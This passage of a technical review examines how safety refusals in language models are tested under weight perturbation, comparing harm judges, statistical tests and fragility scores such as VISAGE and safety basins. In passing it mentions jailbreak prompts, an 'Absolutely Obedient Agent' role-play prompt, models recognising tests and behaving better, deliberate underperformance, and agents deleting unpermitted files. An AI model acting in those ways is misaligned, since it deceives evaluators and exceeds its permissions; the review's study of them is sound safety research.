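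Their network treats a classifier as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the lines between them. It takes a trained classifier and a requested mistake, and predicts a change for every weight and bias. It scales the weight changes to the root-mean-square weight of each layer. Adding the changes to the original classifier gives a mutant without retraining.

On nine classifiers that the network had not seen in training, its predictions pointed partly in the right direction. Their median cosine similarity to the true changes was 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match and a random direction scores close to 0. But they reconstructed the actual weights poorly, with a median error 1.03 times the size of the true change. This is slightly worse than predicting no change, which would score exactly 1.

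The predicted changes were typically about two thirds as long as the true ones, but the resulting mutants made a median of 1.37 times as many new errors as the retrained models. A shorter change can therefore do more damage than a longer one, so even a correct conversion between noise levels doesn't guarantee equal damage.

To separate the effect of a change's size from that of its direction, Ahmed and colleagues also made random changes of the same length as each predicted one. They then compared all the mutants with real faults in 12 classifiers, scoring the overlap between the inputs on which each mutant and the real fault went wrong from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). The median score was 0.181 for the learned mutants, 0.130 for mutants made by retraining, 0.117 for the random changes and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. Among the differences tested, only the learned operator's advantage over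 DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. The random changes scored about twice as high as DeepMutation++, which suggests choosing a suitable size accounts for a good part of the gain, although the study did not test that difference.

The method is far from working on language models. The largest classifier in the collection had 0.67 million connections, and the researchers left out three classifiers with 6.9 to 12.7 million connections because training on them took too much memory and time. If someone could scale the method up, the natural training data for a safety test would be language models paired with their fine-tuned versions, and Hugging Face already hosts many such pairs.

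## Deciding that a mutant has lost its safety behaviour

A software test can instantly compare a program's output with the right answer, but a harmful request has no single right answer. A model can refuse it in many ways, and a mutant, which is a copy with noise in its weights, may produce text that neither refuses nor helps. Someone has to read and judge each answer. Testing 200 mutants on 300 requests produces 60,000 answers, so testers usually use an automatic judge.

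### Refusal phrases, classifiers and language models as judges

The judge that takes the least compute is a program that searches each answer for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", and counts the answer as harmful if it finds none. Peng and colleagues used the list of phrases that comes with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. This method was the fastest option, and an earlier study had found that it flagged harmful content about as well as GPT-4 did. But that study dealt with fine-tuned models, which still write normal sentences.

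A harm classifier is a model trained on labelled examples specifically to judge whether an answer is harmful. Liu and colleagues used two. One is a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 that comes with HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The other is Meta's Llama Guard 3, which labels an answer safe or unsafe. Classifiers can correctly label a refusal in unexpected words, but they are reliable only on answers that resemble their training examples.

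*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of four automatic judges, including both of these classifiers. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four models and collected human ratings for 6,642 of the answers. On average, the judges did slightly better than chance. People rated only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the result applies to hard cases rather than everyday use. Answers from a damaged model are probably hard cases too, because the researchers attribute part of the failure to attacks that distort the model's text, and weight noise also distorts text.

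One proposed correction is to multiply the measured attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. If a judge flags 30% of answers and half of those are harmful, the corrected rate is 15%. The tester would have to remeasure precision at every noise level, because mutants produce more nonsense as the noise grows.

A tester can also have a general-purpose language model judge answers according to written instructions. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge quantised models. Its instructions count an answer as safe if it refuses or contains no unsafe content. A nonsensical answer contains no unsafe content, so this judge would probably rate it safe, whereas a phrase list would count it as harmful.

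### Nonsense counted as harm

The clearest case comes from Liu and colleagues' tests of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Rounding both its weights and its activations to 4 bits raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 3,232 and cut its average accuracy on 11 standard tasks from 68% to 31%. A model this damaged can hardly write a sentence. The HarmBench classifier found no harmful answers, Llama Guard 3 flagged 72% of them, and the phrase list counted 100% as harmful. Llama Guard may have reacted to the harmful request, which it reads along with the answer, but that is a guess.

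Peng and colleagues published sample answers from Meta's LLaMA2-7B-chat at five points along one random direction. The table summarises them.

| α | Simple arithmetic question | Request for a tutorial on computer viruses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| −0.25 | Right answer | Gives guidelines |
| 0 (original) | Right answer | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Complains that the question is unclear | Refuses |
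| 0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |

The copy at −0.25 has lost its safety behaviour but can still do arithmetic, and the reverse is true of the copy at 0.25. The copies at either end of the range have lost both, and a phrase list would count their answers as harmful although they are of no use to anyone. Peng and colleagues also measured perplexity along this direction and found that the model stayed fluent until α passed about ±0.4, so most of the harmful answers they counted at smaller changes were probably genuinely harmful.

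Even the fluent answer at −0.25 is hard to classify. It advises the would-be virus writer to start from the needs of the people they are trying to help, which would not help them write a virus. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would have called it harmful, because they rated attempts to comply as harmful whether or not the instructions would work. That standard is better for measuring refusal, but a tester who wants to know how dangerous a mutant is would also need to check the content.

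Phrase lists can also make the reverse error. Peng and colleagues tested the base version of LLaMA2, which has had no safety training, using the chat version's system prompt. That prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. The base model sometimes just repeated the system prompt, and the phrase list counted the repetition as a refusal.

### Nine perturbations and three judges

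Liu and colleagues ran all three measures on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after nine different perturbations. They measured perplexity on ordinary text and averaged task accuracy over the same 11 tasks. The last three columns give the attack success rate according to each judge.

| Change | Perplexity | Task accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Phrase list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
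| 4-bit weights (W4A16) | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
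| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.12 | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

The activation-noise rows are not weight mutants, because the noise is added to the numbers passed between layers (here α is the size of the noise relative to their normal spread), but they are still useful for comparing judges. With mild changes, the three judges' rates stay within about six points of one another. Between the two strongest levels of activation noise, Llama Guard's rate rises from 37.3% to 62.7% and the phrase list's from 31.5% to 56.0%, while the HarmBench classifier's falls from 25.7% to 23.3%. That fall could be chance, but the classifier's rate clearly did not rise as the other two did. At the strongest level, at least 39% of all answers were flagged by Llama Guard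 but not by the HarmBench classifier. Many of those are probably broken text, though a person would have to read them to confirm it.

The same thing happens with weight noise. In a version of the model that had received extra safety training, raising σ from 2 to 3 increased perplexity from 22 to 64 and Llama Guard's rate from 10.7% to 38.0%, while the HarmBench classifier's rate fell from 12.0% to 11.3%.

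Perplexity alone does not predict when the judges will disagree. Weight noise at σ = 2 and activation noise at α = 0.12 left the original model with similar perplexity, 20.8 and 22.3, but Llama Guard flagged nearly three times as many answers under activation noise. Task accuracy was also eight points lower under activation noise, which is a reason to check it as well as perplexity.

### Whether a rise from 32 to 44 could be chance

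Liu and colleagues do not state how many requests they used, but it was almost certainly 300. HarmBench has 400 text requests, and they left out the 100 about copyrighted material, which the benchmark checks by another method. Of the 30 attack success rates in the table, 26 are multiples of 1/300. The other four are multiples of 1/600, as an average of two runs would be.

By the HarmBench classifier's count, then, weight noise at σ = 1 raised the number of harmful answers from 32 to 44. Suppose the noise really did nothing, and every answer had the same probability of being harmful. The best estimate of that probability comes from pooling both sets, which gives 76 out of 600, or 12.7%. The difference between two sets of 300 answers would then vary with a standard error of

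$$SE = \sqrt{0.127 \times 0.873 \times \left(\frac{1}{300} + \frac{1}{300}\right)} \approx 0.027$$

The observed difference, 0.040, is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 14% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, so this rise is not statistically significant.

The calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but both models answered the same requests. A better test looks only at the requests where the verdict changed. A rise of 12 harmful answers could mean that 12 refusals turned into help and nothing moved the other way, and an imbalance that large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 tries. It could also mean that 30 refusals turned into help and 18 harmful answers turned into refusals, and an imbalance that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The rise is significant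 at the 5% level only if nine or fewer harmful answers turned into refusals. Testers should publish the verdict on every request, because totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction.

The evidence is clearer for stronger changes. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the count from 32 to 63, a rise with a probability of less than 0.1% by chance, even by the cruder test. For weight noise, only the rise at σ = 2, from 32 to 50, passes that test, with a probability of about 3%. All 27 rates for the perturbed models are higher than the original's, which also suggests a real effect, although the rates are not independent because the three judges read the same answers. An 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as the one at σ = 1 would require about 1,100 requests for each model.

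### Statistical killing

Researchers who mutate image classifiers ran into the same problem earlier. Retraining an unaltered network changes its accuracy slightly, so a mutant that scores a little lower than the original may be no worse. Jahangirova and Tonella therefore proposed replacing the single failed test with a comparison between groups, now known as statistical killing. The tester produces 20 or more versions of both the original and the mutant and measures the accuracy of each. The test set kills the mutant only if the difference is statistically significant, with a probability under 5%, and also large compared with the variation between runs. The measure of size is Cohen's *d*:

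$$d = \frac{\text{mean accuracy of originals} - \text{mean accuracy of mutants}}{\text{standard deviation between runs}}$$

They required a *d* of at least 0.2. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021), a tool that imitates real mistakes in training programs, raised the minimum to 0.5 and used 20 training runs each for the original and the mutant. *Deep4ge* (2026), which collects records of faulty training runs, still follows that rule.

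The alternative is to count a mutant as killed when its accuracy drops by more than a fixed amount, but Jahangirova and Tonella showed that this can work badly. On one of their networks, the statistical rule killed mutants with Gaussian noise in their weights, even though accuracy fell by more than 1% in only 56% of the runs and never by more than 5%. A tester who made one run and looked for a 1% drop would have missed the kill almost half the time.

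Weight mutants need repeated runs even though they involve no retraining. Kim and colleagues applied one operator, activation inverse, twice to the same trained digit classifier, and the two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points.

Retraining a large language model 20 times for a test is impractical, but a tester can draw the noise 20 times and sample the original model's answers 20 times. Statistical killing can then show whether an operator at a given setting, such as noise of a certain size, tends to damage the model, but not whether any one copy is damaged. A fragility score that counts damaged copies therefore needs a separate test for each copy, with the requests as the repeated measurements, as in the comparison of 32 with 44.

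Cohen's *d* is also a poor measure of safety loss on its own. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 1.0% of requests, its mutants do so for 1.4%, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points. The difference has a *d* of 1, which is large by convention, but the mutants give only one more harmful answer per 250 requests. A minimum rise in percentage points is easier to interpret.

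The verdict on weak mutants can depend on which runs the tester draws. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) trained 200 copies of a digit classifier and 200 of each of five mutants, made by deleting part of the training data. They then applied *DeepCrime*'s rule repeatedly to random groups of 20.

| Training data deleted | Comparisons in which the rule declared a kill |
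|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 9% | 45% |
| 12% | 47% |
| 19% | 85% |
| 31% | 100% |

Two testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the mutant with 9% deleted because they trained different copies. Tambon and colleagues propose reporting the probability of a kill instead of a yes or no. The 6% in the first row is about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate allows. If all 200 copies in a fragility test kept their safety behaviour, that rate would still label about ten of them as damaged, so the model could appear to have a fragility of 5%.

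Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a test that needs no harm judge. The tester samples several answers from the original model and several from the changed one, and a separate program scores how similar each pair is in meaning. If the change had no effect, answers from different models should be as similar as answers from the same model. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. The test would work well for detecting that a mutant behaves differently, but it can't show whether the mutant's safety behaviour is damaged.

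### Separating lost safety from lost capability

A rule for deciding that a mutant has lost its safety behaviour has to include a check that the mutant still works. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), which studies models whose weights change while they are in use, applies such a check to each answer. A language model first discards gibberish and unfilled templates, and the safety judge evaluates only the remaining answers. A plain refusal passes this filter, as it should.

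The attack success rate can be calculated over all requests or only over those that get a coherent answer. Suppose a mutant answers half of the requests with nonsense, 20% with harmful help and 30% with refusals. Its attack success rate is 20% of all requests but 40% of its coherent answers. The first figure better reflects the harm the mutant could do, and the second its tendency to comply when it can still write coherently. Reporting all three shares lets the reader calculate either rate.

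To classify a whole mutant, a tester could first check its accuracy on ordinary tasks. A mutant that scores below 90% of the original's accuracy counts as broken, however it responds to harmful requests. Any other mutant has lost safety behaviour if its rate of coherent harmful answers is at least five percentage points higher than the original's and the increase is statistically significant. Broken mutants stay in the total as a separate category.

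In Liu and colleagues' results, the choice of minimum changes the verdict on four of the nine perturbations. With a minimum of 90%, the HarmBench classifier and the cruder significance test, only the model with 4-bit weights counts as having lost its safety behaviour. Five others are broken and three show no clear loss. Lowering the minimum to 80% moves four of the broken models into the lost-safety group and leaves only the one with the strongest activation noise as broken. The lower minimum is more cautious, because a model that has lost a fifth of its task accuracy may still be able to help with a simple crime. The tester should fix the minimum before seeing the results.

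### Conduct that refusal tests miss

All these judges read one answer to one request. But models increasingly work as agents on long tasks, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and an agent can do harm without being asked to, for example by deleting files it had no permission to touch. In such cases there is no harmful request to refuse, so a judge has to read the record of the agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a limit.

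Small losses also add up over a long task. If noise gives a mutant a 1% chance of overstepping at each step, it will overstep at least once in 63% of tasks with 100 steps. A list of 300 single requests could easily miss a change that small.

Capability suffers in the same way. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish about 90% of 100-step tasks without an error, and one that gets 99% right about 37%. Noise that hardly affects short answers could therefore push a mutant below the minimum task score on long tasks, which leaves a narrower range of noise levels in which to measure lost safety separately from lost capability. The two losses are also harder to tell apart, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder may have ignored a rule or misread a path.

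A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. A list of blunt requests for bombs and viruses is easy to recognise as a test. If the original refuses only because it recognises the test, and noise disrupts that recognition, the mutant will seem to have lost safety behaviour that the original never had outside tests. If the mutant still recognises the test, both models will look safe. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which noise exposed safety failures that ordinary testing had missed, including work on models that deliberately underperform.

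Before testing the mutants, a tester can give the original model the same requests in two settings, an obvious test and a realistic piece of work. If the original refuses less often in the realistic setting, the mutants need testing there too, and a fragility score from the obvious test applies only to behaviour in obvious tests.

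## Fragility scores and what random perturbation has shown

To compare two models, a tester has to combine the results from many mutants into one number, such as the share of mutants that have lost their safety behaviour. Researchers have mostly averaged a safety measure over the mutants instead, which avoids setting a threshold for damage but hides how the damage is distributed across them.

### Three definitions

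Peng and colleagues proposed VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". It is the average safety margin of the mutants, and a mutant's safety margin is 100 minus its attack success rate (ASR) in per cent:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\left[100 - \text{ASR}(\alpha)\right], \quad \text{subject to } \text{ASR}(\alpha) < 100$$

Here α is the size of the change as a fraction of each layer's norm, and every size from −0.5 to 0.5 counts equally. The tester computes this average along several random directions and takes the mean. A model that refused every harmful request at every size would score 100.

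Suppose a model refuses every harmful request up to α = ±0.3 and none beyond. Its VISAGE score, the average over the whole range, is 60, which is also the percentage of undamaged mutants. A model that fulfils 40% of harmful requests at every perturbation size, including zero, also scores 60. VISAGE therefore mixes how safe the original model is with how well its safety survives perturbation.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, subtract the original's performance, so that only the change counts. A model has a σ-basin on a benchmark if

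$$S(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2)}\left[S(\theta + \varepsilon)\right] \le \tau$$

For safety, *S* is the share of harmful requests that get a safe answer. θ is the original weights, ε is noise with a standard deviation of σ on every weight, and τ is the average loss the tester will accept. The test gives a yes or no for a chosen σ and τ, so a tester who wants a number can look for the largest σ that passes.

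The main example is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on the AdvBench requests at σ = 0.003. An average of 0.9 could mean that one mutant in ten fulfilled all of the requests, which would make the fragility 10% at almost any threshold. It could also mean that every mutant fulfilled a tenth of the requests, in which case the fragility would be either 0% or 100%, depending on where the tester sets the threshold.

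The third score is the robustness gap, which Liu and colleagues define as the expected rise in loss:

$$\text{Rob}_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,1)}\left[f(\theta + \rho v)\right] - f(\theta)$$

The loss *f* is the quantity that training pushes down. On safety training data, it is high when the model gives a low probability to the refusal it should have written. Each weight moves by its own random number *v* times the noise scale ρ. For small noise, a step that lowers the loss cancels against the opposite step, which raises it, and only the curvature remains:

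$$\text{Rob}_\rho(\theta) \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2} \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta_i^2}$$

Doubling the noise therefore roughly quadruples the gap. The sum of the curvature over all the weights doesn't show whether the model is mildly sensitive in every direction or extremely sensitive in a few.

| | VISAGE | σ-basin | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it averages | Share of harmful requests not fulfilled | Drop in benchmark score | Rise in loss |
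| Size of the changes | All sizes up to half of each layer's norm | One size, equal for every weight | One size, equal for every weight |
| Harmful answers from the original | Lower the score | Cancel out | Cancel out |
| Result | 0 to 100, higher is sturdier | Yes or no | A number, lower is sturdier |

A model that fulfils half of all harmful requests at every noise level would have an excellent σ-basin and a VISAGE of 50. Reports of a σ-basin or a robustness gap should therefore also give the unperturbed model's attack success rate.

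### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues began with four open models of seven or eight billion weights: LLaMA2-7B-chat and LLaMA3-8B-instruct from Meta, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA2. They moved each model's weights along a random direction in 20 steps. At every step they gave the model the first 80 AdvBench requests and searched its answers for refusal phrases. The models always generated the most probable next token, so any difference between two answers to the same request came from the weights.

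In all four models, the attack success rate stayed near its original level for small changes to the weights and then rose abruptly. The flat region is called the safety basin. It also appeared when Llama Guard 2 judged the answers, and with a second set of requests covering 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. The perturbation sizes tested were about 0.05 apart, so an edge that looks vertical on the plots could be a slope as wide as 5% of the weights' norm.

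An ordinary safety test barely separates these models. Of the 520 AdvBench requests, LLaMA2 fulfilled 1, LLaMA3 fulfilled 2, Mistral 6 and Vicuna 13. Their VISAGE scores differ more, with LLaMA3 highest and Vicuna lowest. In a test on LLaMA2, the average over three perturbation directions was close to the average over eight, so later measurements used three.

They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request. The role-play prompt told the model it was an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". LLaMA3 has no system prompt of its own, so the ranking above uses its score with LLaMA2's.

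| Model | Own prompt | LLaMA2's prompt | No prompt | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 85.32 | 80.68 | 86.56 |
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | none | 90.40 | 81.10 | 78.40 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 20.78 | 52.65 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 64.90 | 75.54 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 56.13 | 77.13 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 73.56 | 81.61 |

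A VISAGE score depends on the system prompt as much as on the model. The older Mistral model's score falls from 74 to 21 without its prompt, and VISAGE alone can't show whether the model's basin became narrower or whether the model was already fulfilling most requests before its weights were perturbed. The newer Mistral model scores higher than Vicuna-7B-v1.5 when each has its own prompt, but lower in the other three columns.

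Peng and colleagues conclude that LLaMA2's prompt makes every model safer, but their numbers support this only in comparison with no prompt. The newer Mistral model and Vicuna-7B-v1.3 both did better with their own prompts.

Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scores 77.37 in the paper's comparison of system prompts but 73.26 in its table on fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. This 4.1-point difference is larger than the 3.8 points Vicuna lost without a system prompt. If 73.26 is right, removing the prompt had no effect. The tables give no margins of error, so I would not read much into differences of less than about five points.

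### Whether broken mutants count

The VISAGE formula ends with the condition that the attack success rate must be below 100%, which can be read in two ways. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average over all the models they sampled, so a mutant that fulfils every request counts as zero. They also call it an "average depth within the safety basin", which suggests that they left such mutants out.

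The paper's own results favour the second reading. In its fluency check, LLaMA2-7B-chat broke down beyond about α = ±0.4, and a phrase list would count the resulting nonsense as harmful. If the harmful rate beyond that point was near 100%, that fifth of the range added almost nothing to the score, and an average over every mutant could hardly exceed 80. The published score is 85.32. This isn't proof, because the fluency check covered only one direction and the score averages over three.

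The choice can reverse a ranking. The table compares two invented models, both of which fulfil every harmful request outside their basins.

| Model | Requests refused inside the basin | Edge of the basin | VISAGE, all mutants | VISAGE, broken mutants left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and deep | 100% | α = ±0.1 | 20 | 100 |
| Wide and shallow | 80% | α = ±0.4 | 64 | 80 |

The narrow model stops refusing entirely after its weights change by a tenth of their norm, yet it gets a perfect score if the tester leaves out the broken mutants. Leaving out these mutants is the same mistake as discarding the worst mutants when grading a model with *DeepMutation*'s rule. Testers who use VISAGE should average over every mutant, or at least report the share they left out.

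### Whether safety fails before other abilities

A safety basin is only interesting if the model still works at its edge. Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B-chat on algebra, history and foreign policy questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They found that the scores changed gradually along the same kind of random direction, and concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

Chen and colleagues found basins for other abilities as well. They perturbed Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and an eight-billion-weight Mistral model and tested them on MMLU for basic language ability, GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval for coding and AdvBench for safety. They attribute the disagreement to how each group scored capability. Peng and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to the answers, while Chen and colleagues used the text it wrote.

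The relative widths of the safety and language basins are the more important result. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the basin for basic language ability, so some mutants stopped refusing but could still use language. In Llama and Qwen, the two basins were about equally wide. A mutant just outside both can no longer do the exam either, so it counts as broken under the rule that separates lost safety from lost capability. For those two models, the edge of the safety basin may show little more than where the whole model collapses.

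LLaMA2-7B-chat seems more like the Mistral model, because Peng and colleagues found high attack success rates at perturbation sizes where it was still fluent. Chen and colleagues also tested three models that read images, and in all three the safety basin was narrower than the basin for recognising text in a picture. Models therefore differ in whether safety fails before other abilities, so a tester has to measure both.

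Not every basin is flat, although Chen and colleagues describe scores inside the basins as literally unchanged. As σ increased, the share of coding problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved fell slowly and then steeply, from 88% at σ = 0 to 86% at 0.0015, 74% at 0.004, 45% at 0.005, 11% at 0.0055 and none at 0.006.

Larger models have wider basins. Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models and found that the smallest, with half a billion weights, had hardly any basin, and its scores fell smoothly as noise increased. The basin of the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight model. They used the same absolute noise on every model, so differences in typical weight size could account for some of this. But Peng and colleagues, who scaled the noise to each layer, also found a wider basin in LLaMA2-13B than in LLaMA2-7B, so differences in weight size probably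 don't explain the whole effect.

### How many random directions are enough

A model with seven billion weights can be perturbed in far more directions than anyone can test. Chen and colleagues plotted one random direction for each model, arguing that different directions gave nearly identical curves. They supported this with a sampling argument.

Suppose that at some noise level no more than 90% of directions are safe. The probability that *n* random directions all turn out safe is then at most 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. This falls below 1% when

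$$0.9^n \le 0.01 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.9} \approx 43.7$$

If a tester tries 44 random directions and none fails, the tester can be 99% confident that more than 90% of directions are safe. This holds even in a space with billions of dimensions, because the calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights. If one direction fails, the tester needs 64 tries in total to make the same claim.

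| Directions tried, none failing | Share of directions that are safe, with 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1% |
| 3 | more than 21% |
| 8 | more than 56% |
| 44 | more than 90% |
| 459 | more than 99% |

Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples and the Clopper–Pearson method, which also works when some directions fail. Because it allows for error on both sides of the estimate, it would need 51 directions instead of 44 if none failed. They report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions form a strict basin for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, meaning the safety score does not fall at all.

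The noise level at which this claim holds is unclear. The paper gives it as σ = 0.01 and reports that the guaranteed share drops to 65% at 0.02. But in its raw results for the same model, the safety score is perfect only up to 0.001, and coding ability is gone by 0.006. These figures can't all be on the same scale. Even if the claim is correct, up to one direction in ten could do some damage, which could mean 20 mutants out of 200.

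In a 2026 preprint, Badkur and Dak found much more variation between random directions. They added Gaussian noise tensor by tensor to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using different random seeds, and measured refusal and several other abilities. The coefficient of variation across seeds (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 67.6% for refusal and under 13% for the other abilities.

Some of that contrast could depend on which mean the standard deviation was divided by. If the figure describes the rate of harmful answers, a standard deviation of two percentage points around a mean of 3% would produce it. If it describes the refusal rate, as the wording suggests, the variation is very large. A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, so it can vary that much only if its average is below roughly 70%, which means the noise must already have removed a good part of the model's refusals.

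This can be true even if random directions are nearly alike. Suppose the model refuses everything inside its basin and nothing outside, and the distance to the edge averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.01 across directions. At a perturbation distance of 0.17, practically every mutant refuses everything, and at 0.23 practically none refuses anything. At 0.195, about 69% refuse everything and 31% refuse nothing, which gives the refusal rate a coefficient of variation of 67%. Such small differences in distance would hardly affect an ability that declines gradually.

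Nobody has shown that this happened in Badkur and Dak's experiment, but it would explain both findings. It would also explain why three directions were enough for VISAGE. VISAGE averages over all perturbation sizes, and a small shift of the edge affects only a small part of that range, so in the same example its score would vary by only one or two points between directions. A tester who measures at a single noise level near the edge needs many more directions.

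The edges may differ by more than this. In the sample answers that Peng and colleagues published, LLaMA2-7B-chat fulfilled the virus request at α = −0.25 but refused it at 0.25, even though the two changes are equally random and the same size. This is only one request, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that every direction looks the same.

Sampling a model's words at random can add to the variation. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four unmodified models on 876 harmful requests, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). Between 18% and 28% of the requests were refused in some of the 20 configurations but not in others. A tester who samples should therefore run the original model with as many seeds as the mutants, to measure how much variation occurs without mutation.

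### Whether the scoring creates the sudden edge

A sceptic could object that the basin is a product of all-or-nothing scoring. A model that always writes the most probable token keeps refusing as long as refusal is the most probable option, even by a small margin. Its probabilities might shift steadily as soon as any noise is added, but the score would not change until another option became more probable than refusal.

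Suppose an answer begins with either "Sorry" or "Sure". If noise lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 99% to 60%, the loss on that token rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the model still refuses. If more noise lowers the probability from 51% to 49%, the loss rises by only 0.04, but the model now helps instead of refusing. The robustness gap would mainly reflect the first change, and VISAGE would reflect only the second.

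Chen and colleagues accept part of the objection. When they tested likelihood, the probability the model assigns to given text, their curve for Qwen2.5-7B was smooth and had no basin. They argue that success or failure at a task is still a legitimate measure, and that a threshold doesn't fully explain the basin. As evidence, they asked Qwen2.5-7B and nine perturbed copies for a plan to hack a government database. Each model always chose its most probable token, so the wording could change only if the noise changed which token was most probable at some point. The wording did change, but all ten models still refused.

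This evidence is weak because it comes from one request, and all six printed answers begin with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with". The answers differ only after the refusal has begun, so a simple threshold on the first few tokens would produce the same result. The comparison of model sizes is better evidence. The half-billion-weight model was scored in the same all-or-nothing way and had no clear basin, so the scoring alone can't create one.

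The objection still matters in practice because many deployed models sample their words. If "Sorry" has a 60% probability and "Sure" has the other 40%, a model that always picks the most likely word refuses every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities starts with "Sure" in 40% of attempts. Peng and colleagues tested only the first kind, so a basin with a flat floor in their test could have a sloping floor for users. Running the same mutants with sampling would show whether it does.

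Likelihood can also mislead in the opposite direction. Badkur and Dak added very strong noise (σ = 2) to one part of a single layer and scored the model on MMLU in two ways. The model kept 47.4% of its original performance when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but only 4.4% when it had to write its answers. In 93.1% of the written responses, the scoring program could not find an answer.

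Even the 47.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because MMLU questions have four options and a model that originally scored 70% would keep 36% of its performance by guessing. Badkur and Dak conclude that likelihood can't establish that a modified model can write usable answers. Likewise, a low loss on refusal examples shows only that the model assigns high probability to a refusal it is given, so the tester still has to have it generate responses to see whether it refuses. Likelihood is more useful as an early warning, because it can show refusals weakening before any of them fail.

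### Mutants that do better than the original

Some mutants refuse more than the original does. Peng and colleagues saw this with jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection of prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Many of these prompts came from a program that searches for a character string that works on one particular model. Some slightly perturbed copies of LLaMA2 and Vicuna resisted them much better than the originals.

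The LLaMA2 result rests on only six prompts that were supposed to work on that model, and only four of them did, so each prompt accounts for 17 percentage points. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, though, because a prompt fitted to exact weights can easily stop working when the weights change, and the success rate of prompts chosen because they work has more room to fall than to rise.

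Ordinary lists of harmful requests have the opposite bias. A model that refuses 519 out of 520 requests can improve on only one, so almost any change in its score must be a loss. The original will then look like the safest point in its neighbourhood even if noise turns help into refusal as readily as refusal into help. To detect both kinds of change, the list needs requests that the original sometimes fulfils.

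Peng and colleagues found one such case without jailbreaks. When they removed Vicuna's system prompt, the original model fulfilled more harmful requests than some slightly perturbed copies did. They suggest that Vicuna was rarely trained on conversations without a system prompt, so its refusals in them were poorly developed.

An average can also hide damage when improvements offset it. Suppose a list has 90 plain requests, all of which the original refuses, and 10 jailbreaks that all work on it. A mutant resists eight of the jailbreaks but fulfils eight of the plain requests. Its attack success rate is 10%, the same as the original's, although it now fulfils some harmful requests without a jailbreak. The σ-basin formula would record no loss. Chen and colleagues state that their strict definition assumes noise doesn't improve performance, but that assumption fails when a mutant resists jailbreaks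 that worked on the original. Scoring plain requests and jailbreaks separately avoids the problem.

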